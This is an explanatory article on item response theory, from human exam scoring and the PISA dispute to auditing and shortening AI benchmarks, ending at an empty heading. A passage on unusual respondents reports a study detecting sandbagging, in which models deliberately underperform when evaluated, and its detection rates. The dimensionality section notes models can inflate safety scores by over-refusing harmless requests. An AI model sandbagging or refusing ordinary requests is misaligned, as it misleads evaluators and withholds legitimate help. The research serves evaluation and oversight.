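# Item response theory: from human testing to measuring AI capabilities

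## How item response theory works and what human testing shows

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. An IRT model uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory for human exams in the mid-twentieth century. Large admissions tests such as the Graduate Record Examination use it, and researchers now fit the same models to the answers of AI systems. The usual term for a test taker, human or AI, is "respondent", and the usual term for a single question or task is "item".

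Item response theory addresses a weakness of raw percentage scores. A student who scores 80% may be strong or may have taken an easy test. Similarly, if 70% of a class solves a question, the question may be easy or the class may be strong. Classical test theory, the older approach, uses these percentages anyway. Test makers compensate by trying out questions on representative samples and writing parallel tests of equal difficulty, and they have produced many good tests this way. The problem is worst when two people answer different questions, because their percentages alone don't show how much of the difference comes from ability and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

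### The three formulas

The three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, gives the probability P that a respondent answers an item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Theta (θ) is the respondent's ability, an unobserved number used to explain the answers. The other letters describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is its position on the ability scale. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises near that position. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a respondent of very low ability gets the item right, which is about 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four equally tempting options. A plot of the chance of success, P, against θ is an S-shaped curve that rises from c towards 1.

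If guessing is negligible, as when students must write the answer themselves, c is zero and the formula shrinks to the two-parameter model, or 2PL:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty now succeeds exactly half the time. (With c at 0.25 the figure would be 0.625.) Setting a to 1 for every item leaves the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty:

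P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Supporters of the Rasch model prize the fact that the gap between two people, measured in log-odds of success, is the same on every item. The odds of success are P / (1 − P) = exp(θ − b), so the log-odds are θ − b. When two people answer the same item, the difference in their log-odds is (θ1 − b) − (θ2 − b) = θ1 − θ2, because the difficulty b cancels. In the 2PL the gap is a(θ1 − θ2), which changes from item to item, and in the 3PL the difficulty does not cancel.

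### Item information and adaptive testing

*Data Analysis Using Item Response Theory Methodology* (Thorpe and Favia, 2012) reprints a rule of thumb that counts discrimination values from 1.35 to 1.69 as high, so a 2PL item with a = 1.5 discriminates well. A respondent whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty answers it correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82.

Item information measures how much an examiner learns about a respondent's ability from their answer to an item. In the 2PL, it equals a²P(1 − P). For an item with a = 1.5, information is 0.56 when the respondent's ability matches the item's difficulty (θ = b), 0.34 when they differ by one unit, and 0.02 when they differ by three. A respondent three units above the difficulty gets the item right about 99 times in 100, so the examiner learns little from a right answer. It would take about 23 items three units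 from the respondent's ability to provide as much information as one item that matches it.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Ten of these items placed at the respondent's level give a standard error of about 0.42. Ten placed three units away give about 2, which is close to useless on a scale where most people fall between −2 and 2. High discrimination does not make up for bad placement, since at three units' distance a flatter item, with a = 0.75, gives about twice as much information as the steep one.

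Adaptive testing exploits this by choosing each item according to the answers so far. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (Benton, 2021) describes a typical procedure. The computer starts with a bell curve of plausible abilities, centred on zero. It picks the item with the highest expected information under that curve, then shifts and narrows the curve according to the answer. It stops after a set number of items or when the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Strong students therefore move quickly to hard items. Because students may get different items, counting right answers would be unfair, so the final score is the estimated θ.

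### Estimating abilities and items together

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so the program has to estimate all of them from the table of answers. The fitting can be pictured as a loop that starts with rough abilities, such as each respondent's total score. Using those abilities, the program finds the curve for each item that best matches who got it right. It then holds the curves fixed and finds the θ for each respondent that makes their answers most probable. It repeats both steps with the improved abilities until the estimates barely change.

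Most modern programs assume that abilities follow a bell curve, estimate the item parameters by averaging over that curve, and then score the respondents. Estimating item parameters from existing responses is called calibration. Once the items are calibrated, a program can score a new respondent from a handful of them. If a respondent gets every item right, the answers alone give no finite estimate of ability, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. The program must then also rely on the assumed distribution of abilities.

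The Rasch model allows two items' difficulties to be compared without estimating anyone's ability. Suppose that, among people who got exactly one of items A and B right, 75 solved A and 25 solved B. This 3 to 1 ratio depends only on the two difficulties, because θ cancels just as b did earlier, and B is harder than A by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1 units. The Rasch model also gives the same ability to any two people who answer the same items and get the same number right, whichever ones they got right. The 2PL gives more credit for items with higher discrimination.

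The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling every θ and every b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. These versions fit the data equally well, so analysts choose one by convention, usually by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, an article by proponents of the Rasch model, compares the choice to that between inches and centimetres. The comparison is imperfect because an ability of zero, unlike a length of zero, has no fixed meaning, so a person at 2 is not twice as able as a person at 1.

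### What the models assume

Item response theory relies on assumptions that real tests meet only approximately. One is unidimensionality, which means that a single ability accounts for the differences between respondents. A mathematics test full of long word problems may violate this assumption, because weak readers lose marks on problems whose arithmetic they can do.

Local independence means that, among respondents of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Fitting the model requires this assumption because it involves multiplying the item probabilities together. Questions about the same passage often violate it, because a respondent who misreads the passage loses marks on several questions and the model treats one mistake as several pieces of evidence. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, list local independence among the general assumptions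 of modern IRT, along with the assumption that the probability of success on an item never falls as ability rises.

Invariance is the property that item parameters stay the same across groups of respondents. It requires that two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly whichever group they belong to, though one group may still do better overall. Invariance follows only if the model is true for all the groups, which an analyst has to check, although textbooks often present it as a benefit of IRT. When it fails for an item, psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

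### Origins, and a dispute about misfit

In 1925, before IRT's formulas existed, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone plotted the share of children at each age who correctly answered each of 11 items from the Binet-Simon intelligence test. Thorpe and Favia reprint the figure and interpret it in IRT terms, with age standing in for ability and the age at which a curve crosses 50% as the item's difficulty. Frederic Lord, who later worked at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, replaced age with an unobserved ability in his doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed his own model separately, through work on reading ability and on tests for the military, and published it in 1960.

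Allan Birnbaum presented the 2PL and 3PL in four chapters of Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). Earlier work had used the cumulative normal curve. Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* replaces it with the logistic curve, which is far easier to compute and, after rescaling by a factor of 1.7, always differs from the normal curve by less than 0.01.

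Rasch's model is algebraically the simplest member of this family, but his followers treat it as a standard that test items must meet. Most psychometricians use a model to describe data, so if items differ in steepness, they add a parameter for it. The Rasch school holds that a test is a measurement only if b cancels, so it considers an item that prevents this faulty. *A Procedure for Sample-Free Item Analysis* therefore makes compatibility with the model the essential criterion for keeping an item, where ordinary test makers would look at reliability and validity.

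Real items differ in discrimination, and people guess on multiple-choice tests, so the Rasch model is nearly always false in detail. Dropping the items that don't fit the model may also change what the test measures. But an extra parameter can hide a problem as well as describe it. *The Rasch Paradigm*, a blog post by a Rasch practitioner, asks whether a high discrimination estimate reflects a good item or one that also taps some extraneous factor. That is a fair worry, because the 2PL would give such an item extra weight.

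The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected to the Rasch literature's insistence on a single dimension. Linacre and Fisher reply in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* that anyone who speaks of "more" or "less" of something has already treated it as a dimension. That is true of how people use the words, but it does not show that a particular set of questions measures only one thing.

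### What the formulas add in practice

*Estimating Item Characteristic Curves Without Knowledge of Their Mathematical Form* (Lord, 1968) tested the logistic shape directly. Lord took five items from a regular test administration for which he already had curves that assumed a logistic shape. He then estimated the curves again by an unrelated method that assumed no formula, and reported "surprising agreement" between the two. The journal version, *Item Characteristic Curves Estimated Without Knowledge of their Mathematical Form* (Lord, 1970), is subtitled "A Confrontation of Birnbaum's Logistic Model". Five items is a small sample, but the agreement supports the logistic model because the second method could have produced curves of a different shape.

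Although IRT is the better model, its scores often differ little from those of classical test theory. Xitao Fan complained in 1998 that the field had taken the superiority of IRT for granted, and compared it with classical methods on data from a large statewide assessment in the United States. The two approaches gave closely comparable results for both people and items. The classical item statistics were also about as stable from one sample of students to another as the IRT ones, even though such stability is supposed to be an advantage of IRT. *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (Progar and Sočan, 2008) likewise notes that empirical studies had often failed to find consistent differences. *A Psychometric Replication of Fan (1998)* quotes and disputes a standard handbook of health measurement, which calls the differences between scales built in the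 two ways "trivial".

In an earlier study of more than 500 assessments, Benton found that replacing the plain sum of marks with IRT scores or other optimised weightings raised average reliability (the consistency of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1) from about 0.88 to about 0.89. In theory, making the exam 10% longer would produce the same gain. But the new scores predicted students' other results no better than the old ones.

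These findings are less damaging to IRT than they look. A raw total already ranks people sensibly when everyone answers the same items, so there is little for IRT to correct. Its advantage should appear when people answer different items, as they do in adaptive testing.

### How far adaptive tests can shrink

*Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* (Weiss, 1982) reported that, in live testing, adaptive tests needed half as many items as conventional tests for equal reliability and almost a third as many for equal validity. Validity here means agreement with an outside measure of the ability.

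An experiment from the same Minnesota laboratory produced mixed results for adaptive testing. In *An Alternate-Forms Reliability and Concurrent Validity Comparison* (Kingsbury and Weiss, 1980), 472 undergraduates took a 120-item paper test, then two adaptive and two conventional vocabulary tests of 30 items each. The two adaptive tests agreed with each other better than the two conventional tests did at every length beyond two items. But beyond four items, the conventional tests correlated more highly with the paper test, which was the standard for comparison. Kingsbury and Weiss suspected, among other things, that they had calibrated the items on too few people and that the conventional tests shared some feature of method with the paper test.

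Benton found a smaller gap of the same kind in 159 real exams, each sat by at least 5,000 students. Most were GCSEs and A levels, which English pupils take at about 16 and 18. He used the students' actual answers to simulate half-length versions, then compared their reliability, as calculated by the IRT model, and how well their scores tracked each student's results in all their other exams. The table converts both measures into the length of a randomly shortened test that would do equally well. These rows use a version of the 2PL for questions worth several marks.

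| Half-length version | Worth, by the model's reliability | Worth, by prediction of other exams |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, different items for each student | 81% of full length | 69% |
| Best fixed set, same items for everyone | 71% | 66% |
| Random set | 51% | 50% |

Choosing items well clearly helps, but adapting them to each student adds only three points by the outside measure, compared with the ten the model predicted. The discrepancy largely disappeared when Benton repeated the exercise on simulated data, for which the IRT model is true by construction, so he attributes it to misfit between the model and the real data. The standard checks had not revealed this problem. On one common index, the model fitted 152 of the 159 exams adequately. A model's own estimate of its precision is therefore a poor substitute for an outside criterion.

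His design somewhat understates the benefit of adaptive testing. A real adaptive test draws on a large bank of items, whereas his could draw only on the items in the exam itself, a median of 32. His large samples did avoid a bias that overstates the benefit. Operational tests often calibrate items on a few hundred people, and an algorithm that selects for high discrimination will tend to pick items whose discrimination the calibration overestimated.

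### PISA and the question of invariance

The best-known dispute over IRT concerns the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Students receive different booklets of questions, and in 2006 half of them saw no reading questions. The OECD used a form of the Rasch model to put all students' scores on one scale. This works only if the questions keep the same relative difficulty in every country.

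The Danish statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed the 2006 PISA reading data. In a 2014 paper, they reported strong evidence that the Rasch model did not fit and very strong evidence of differential item functioning between countries. Rankings changed greatly depending on which questions were used. The British education magazine TES reported in *Pisa rankings are 'utterly wrong'* that Canada could have come anywhere from 2nd to 25th, Japan from 8th to 40th and the United Kingdom from 14th to 30th.

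Andreas Schleicher, then the OECD's deputy director for education, answered the critics in TES's *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (2013). He pointed out that they had used one of 13 booklets, with as few as 250 students in some countries, and that PISA already published a range of ranks for each country. He also called it nonsense to expect no variation on individual questions. He argued that countries that stress algebra will do relatively well on it, and that a test without such differences would cover only what every school teaches in the same way.

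The complaint about small samples is fair, since rankings are less stable with fewer questions and fewer students. But it doesn't explain away the misfit, and the published paper also reported tests on the other booklets with reading items. Schleicher concedes the critics' statistical point in his algebra example. If relative difficulty varies by country, a ranking partly reflects the mix of questions, and the OECD has to defend that mix on the grounds that its members agreed on it.

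A later study, *How robust are cross-country comparisons of PISA scores* (2018), tested how much the choice of model matters when the questions stay the same. It re-scaled PISA results under several alternatives, including one that let item difficulty and discrimination vary by country. For the 2015 science scores of OECD countries, most correlations between the original and altered country results were around 0.99, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019). At that correlation, the scatter is about 14% of the spread between countries. Neighbours in the middle of the table could still swap places, but a fall from 2nd to 25th would be very unlikely.

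So the averages barely changed with a different formula, but the ranks changed a lot with different questions, at least when the sets were small. The OECD now checks whether each question works the same way across countries and languages, as its *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages* describes for the 2018 round. Full invariance is still not achievable. *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies* concludes that the usual criteria for it are too strict for surveys of many countries, and looks for looser ones.

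## Analyses of AI answers question by question

IRT needs only a table of right and wrong answers, so the respondents can be computer programs. In their 2016 paper *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues fitted the 3PL to 128 classifiers, programs that sort data points into categories. The classifiers came from 15 families, including decision trees and neural networks. Each data point was an item, and a classifier got it right if it named the labelled category. The researchers added seven artificial respondents: one always right, one always wrong, three that guessed at random, one that always named the most common category, and one that always named the rarest. They extended the work in a 2019 journal article.

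As expected, difficulty closely followed the share of classifiers that got a data point wrong, and the researchers called IRT overkill for anyone who wants difficulty alone. The guessing parameter, c, lost its usual meaning. On an artificial dataset with three categories, a guesser should succeed about a third of the time, but c ranged from almost 0 to 0.71 across four example items. The researchers concluded that c only gives the curve more freedom to fit the data.

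Discrimination was the most useful parameter. The researchers had deliberately corrupted 20 of the 200 points in the artificial dataset, and exactly those 20 had negative discrimination, which means that the chance of success falls as ability rises.

A wrong label produces this pattern. Suppose a point lies deep among the blue points but carries the label "red". Good classifiers answer "blue" and are marked wrong, while some poor ones answer "red" by accident and are marked right. One of the corrupted points had a = −1.57, b = −1.0 and c = 0. With these values, the formula gives a classifier of ability −2 an 83% chance of success and a classifier of ability 1 a 4% chance.

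This also explains why many classifiers got higher ability scores than the one that matched every label. That classifier matched the wrong labels too, which good classifiers don't do, so the fit lowered its ability. It rose to the top once the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination. On real medical data, negative discrimination was weaker evidence of a wrong label. It usually appeared where a patient's record resembled those in the other category, which could mean a wrong label or just an unusual patient.

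### Finding faulty benchmark questions

Benchmarks for language models contain wrong answer keys, and newer benchmarks often copy them from older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the answers of 114 AI models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to search for these errors. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The other four test whether reward models, which score other models' responses during training, can pick the best of several responses to a prompt.

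Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model. It adds a ceiling, d, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong respondent matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The study first estimated each AI model's ability from the 16,300 items on which success correlated positively with overall accuracy. It then held the abilities fixed and fitted two curves to every item, one with d set to 1, so that the probability of success rises towards 1 as ability grows, and one with d set to 0, so that it falls towards 0. It flagged an item if the falling curve fitted better. A hard item with a correct answer key is not flagged, provided that the strongest models do better on it than the rest.

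The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 fitted items. Checking every item by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 was given other models' arguments for and against each item's answer key and classified the key as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Setting aside matters of taste, it classified the key as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. It classified the key as wrong or a matter of taste for 81% of all 874 flagged items, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

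Some of the errors in the answer keys are obvious. One question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The keyed answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. Another question asks how far prey travels after a hawk drops it. The original key was correct, but the benchmark MMLU-Pro's builders introduced a wrong one when they expanded the question to ten options. JudgeBench reuses the question with the same wrong key.

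Other cases are harder to judge. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, which pair a terse response with a detailed one that contains a planted error, to test whether a judge prefers style to substance. Sometimes the terse response is useless, as when a request for a program gets one sentence restating the request. But if strong models share a bias toward long responses, they will also reject good terse ones, and GPT-5.4 may have the same bias. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but this does not rule out a bias common to all the models. Land and Bikel acknowledge this limitation and also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand.

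Some of the false alarms came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two independent experts each had to answer correctly. The method flagged 6 of its 165 questions. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check them, so they treated every GPQA answer key as correct and counted all six flags as mistakes. Weaker models guessed almost at random on these questions, while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of answers. By this count the hit rate on GPQA was zero, so the 81% will not hold for a hard, carefully checked benchmark.

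A simpler method that doesn't use IRT also finds many mislabelled items. It ranks items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% were mislabelled, compared with 95% for the IRT method. The table shows the percentage of mislabelled items in each method's top 100 as the number of AI models decreases.

| AI models | IRT method | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
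|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

IRT cannot estimate an item's discrimination if every model fails it, so Land and Bikel had to drop such items before fitting. They inspected by hand the 27 items that every generative model failed, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste. The questions that every model fails are therefore a good place to start when auditing a benchmark.

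In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for flawed items. They reasoned that reporting an average score implicitly assumes the Rasch model, under which no two items should be negatively correlated. They therefore flagged items that had low or negative correlations with the rest. Human experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items on each of nine benchmarks. The experts found real flaws in 84% of these items on one benchmark and in a smaller share on each of the others.

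The definition of a flaw was broad and included faults in the automatic grading. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. When the team checked the first 100 questions of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, about 30 were faulty by this definition, nearly all because of grading, so even a random sample would have a fairly high hit rate. The grading errors are still a real discovery, because nobody can find them by reading only the questions and answer keys.

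### Finding unusual respondents

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with high benchmark scores, is a modern counterpart to the always-right classifier of 2016. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. The model may have seen the benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its answers alone are not enough to determine which.

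A related check looks for a respondent that fails easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried it on sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They told models to act with maximum caution, either on every item or only on some. The check caught at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording of the instruction, at a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the uniform cases, because a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier ability estimate caught most of the uniform cases. However, these models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

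### One ability or several

All these methods rank AI models along a single line, which assumes unidimensionality. This assumption fails for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, scoring a response as correct if it earned credit on the benchmark. They fitted a 2PL to each benchmark separately, then examined how many underlying factors would explain the resulting abilities of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

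Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything. The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors, and the researchers say they cannot clearly decide between two and three.

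Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a multidimensional IRT model, which gives each respondent several abilities and estimates how much each item depends on them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted it to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what the benchmarks were for. Ai2 identified the two resulting dimensions as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore partly mean that the tested model mixed up the people in the question.

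Safety is one dimension in Ai2's analysis and two or three in the other because the number of dimensions depends on which benchmarks are included. When an analysis includes half a dozen reasoning tests, the differences between reasoning and safety outweigh the finer differences within safety. Ai2 also reports that BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a rule that uses only a model's average score on the benchmark. This comparison doesn't show that the extra dimension helps, because the simple rule also ignores which questions are hard.

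A single ability explains more about AI answers when the tests measure capability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They compared how well statistical models with different sets of abilities separate right from wrong answers in held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model with a single ability scored 0.90, while the one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark scored 0.95.

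### Linked questions and translated questions

Hardy and colleagues also tested local independence. They compared six possible structures of ability and, across many random samples of items, looked for pairs of items whose answers remained correlated after accounting for each structure. They found such pairs under every structure, including the best. The benchmark labels did not explain the pairs either, since some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark. An IRT model that ignores these correlations overstates its precision, as it does in human tests that ask several questions about one passage.

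The dispute over PISA was about whether questions keep their relative difficulty from country to country. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, examined a similar problem for AI. They gave about 100 language models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the same 400 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU in seven. They then fitted IRT models to each language separately.

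Item difficulty was moderately consistent across languages, but discrimination was hardly consistent at all. For the mathematics problems, the 2PL difficulties scored 0.53 and the discriminations 0.19 on a scale of agreement where 1 means that every language puts the items in the same order. To find the items responsible, Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the items to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the rest. Difficulty had shifted significantly for 48.3% of the tested items in mathematics and 31.8% in MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate in MMLU, and Swahili and Telugu had the highest rates in mathematics. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points.

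These percentages exclude the items chosen for their stability, so the shares of all items would be nearer 36% and 24%. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might handle Swahili better. Even so, item parameters from the English version of a benchmark can't safely be used to score the translated one. This test of invariance is narrower than usual because the same AI models answered every version. It can show whether items change between versions, but not whether an item works the same way for different families of models.

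### Too few respondents

Human testing programmes calibrate their items on hundreds or thousands of people, while AI benchmarks have thousands of items and often fewer than 100 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that having so few models can inflate the highest discrimination estimates. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On the safety benchmark AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their original discrimination on average. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the figure to 68%. Benton's large samples avoided this selection bias.

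Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulation, which allows a comparison of the estimates with the true values. They took realistic item parameters and distributions of ability from six language-model benchmarks, generated artificial tables of answers under three common IRT models, and varied the set-up over 18,000 conditions. They compared four estimation tools:

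- marginal maximum likelihood, the usual method in human testing;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples of plausible parameter values;
- variational inference, which replaces that sampling with a quicker approximation;
- a pseudo-Siamese neural network, which learns to estimate abilities and item parameters.

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could handle them but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. A typical benchmark has many items, few models and clusters of similar abilities, so it can run into both problems. As with Benton's simulated exams, the artificial answers fit an IRT model better than real ones do, so the estimators may perform even worse on real answers.

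Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find faulty questions. Land and Bikel's results are consistent with that, since their hit rate fell only slightly with 57 models but noticeably with 29. Estimating every item's discrimination accurately is harder, and a sample large enough to spot wrong answer keys may be too small for it.

### Dependence on the pool of models

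A more basic objection is that IRT measures AI models only against one another. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the 2016 study, made this objection in the tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). An AI system's estimated ability depends on the abilities of the other systems tested, and the choice of those systems is often arbitrary. The problem is worst for adversarial benchmarks, whose builders keep the questions that particular models fail.

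Some of this dependence on the pool of AI models is harmless. The zero of the scale is a convention, so adding stronger models can lower every model's ability estimate without changing the gaps between them. If the IRT model were exactly true, the relative difficulties of the questions would not depend on the pool either. The dependence is therefore a problem to the extent that this invariance fails. For example, a simple question in Swahili will look hard in a pool of models trained mostly on English.

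Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or blends of a few base models, which adds to the problem. If 50 descendants of one model share a weakness, the fit treats it as 50 independent failures, and the item looks harder than it would in a more varied pool. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the entries by general ability, adjusting for size, type of training and contributor, the overall order stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The adjustments correct for more than relatedness, so the change can't all be attributed to it.

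One remedy is to choose the pool of models carefully. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two had right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, though they concede that the effective number of independent respondents is still below 114. Truong and colleagues found that their hit rate on GSM8K rose as they added models from more organisations. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues saw an advantage in relative measurement because someone choosing among the available classifiers wants to know how they compare, which makes a varied pool of those classifiers the right one.

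A more radical reply is to derive difficulty from what a task demands. The tutorial's example is addition. More digits make a sum harder, and so does carrying, but 111111111 + 333333333 is easy despite its length. In the linear logistic test model, experts rate each item j on several such demands, q1, q2 and so on, and the item's difficulty is a weighted sum of the ratings:

b_j = w1·q_j1 + w2·q_j2 + …

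This difficulty then goes into the Rasch formula. The model can predict performance on a question that nobody has answered yet, which ordinary IRT cannot do. If the model fits much worse than a Rasch model with freely estimated difficulties, the experts have missed an important demand. The objection still partly applies, because the weights w come from a pool of respondents.

Measurement layouts are Bayesian models that link the demands of each task to one or more capabilities. They can estimate a single AI system's capabilities from its own successes and failures, without using results from other systems. But somebody has to know what makes a task hard. That is easy for addition and much harder for an open-ended task, although Lalor and colleagues describe using GPT-4 to rate the linguistic demands of questions automatically.

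## Experiments on shortening benchmarks

If IRT describes AI answers well, a new model's answers to a few calibrated items should be enough to predict its score on the whole benchmark. This could save a lot of time and money. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) quotes figures of more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or over $10,000 in usage fees, for running a single model on HELM, a broad suite of language tests. Developers also run the same benchmarks many times while they build a model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that these evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

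Experiments on shortening benchmarks share a design. Researchers start with AI models' answers to every item and use some of the models to calibrate the items. For each remaining model, they reveal only a few answers, predict its full score, and compare the prediction with the known score. The usual measure is the absolute error in percentage points, averaged over these models. This comparison is a more demanding test than an IRT model's own estimate of its precision, which overstated the precision in Benton's study of English exams.

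Any method for shortening a benchmark has to beat the plain average score on a random sample of items. Suppose a model would get 50% on the full benchmark and answers 100 random items. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

### How tinyBenchmarks works

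Maia Polo and colleagues begin with a 2PL that has several abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + … − β)))

Each a measures how much the item depends on one of the abilities, and a larger β makes the item harder. The researchers tried models with 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the one that best predicted held-out answers.

Next they treat each item as a point whose coordinates are its fitted parameters, and group nearby points with a standard clustering algorithm. With a budget of 100 items, the algorithm forms 100 clusters. The item closest to the centre of each cluster represents the others in it, and its weight is the cluster's share of the benchmark, so an item that stands for 30 out of 1,000 counts for 3%. The chosen items are meant to reflect the whole benchmark, including its very easy and very hard parts, whereas adaptive testing looks for the most informative items.

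The first estimate of the full score is the weighted score on these representatives. The second estimator, performance-IRT or p-IRT, also accounts for the items the new model was not run on. It holds the item parameters fixed, estimates the model's abilities from its answers, and uses them to calculate the model's chance of answering each remaining item correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the model gets 70 right out of the 100 it is run on, and the formula predicts an average of 65% on the other 900. The expected total is 70 + 585 = 655 right answers, so the p-IRT estimate is 65.5%.

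If the IRT model fits badly, p-IRT will be wrong however many items the new model runs. Generalised p-IRT, or gp-IRT, therefore mixes the two estimates. If the weighted representatives give 69% and the mixing weight λ is one half, gp-IRT gives 67.25%. The weight on the representatives is

λ = e² / (e² + v/(4n))

Here e is the typical error of the IRT predictions in a trial on the calibration models, v is the variance of a single answer, and n is the number of items run. The default factor of 4 allows for representatives being less noisy than random items. A model that gets 70% of items right has v = 0.21. With 100 items, λ is then 0.5 when e is about 2.3 points. With 400 items and the same e, λ rises to 0.8, because extra answers make the direct estimate more precise but do not correct errors in the IRT model.

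### What tinyBenchmarks achieved

The main test used 395 models from an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, three quarters of them for calibration. On MMLU, 100 of the roughly 14,000 items were enough for an average error of about 2 points. In one random split, the error stayed within 4 points for every held-out model except one very weak one. For the whole leaderboard, 180 items instead of 29,000 were enough for a similar error, although the short version that Maia Polo and colleagues released has 600.

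Most of that saving does not depend on IRT. By the calculation above, about 400 random MMLU items would also give an error of 2 points, which is a 35-fold reduction. Clustering and the IRT correction together reduce the number of items by a further factor of about four.

In one harder split, the researchers calibrated on older models and tested on the most recent quarter, and the error stayed at about 2 points. In another, they tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Clusters built directly from patterns of right and wrong answers did much worse on these models, while clusters built from IRT parameters did only slightly worse. Maia Polo and colleagues still warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause larger errors, and advised users to recalibrate regularly with newer models.

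### Fluid Benchmarking and the ability scale

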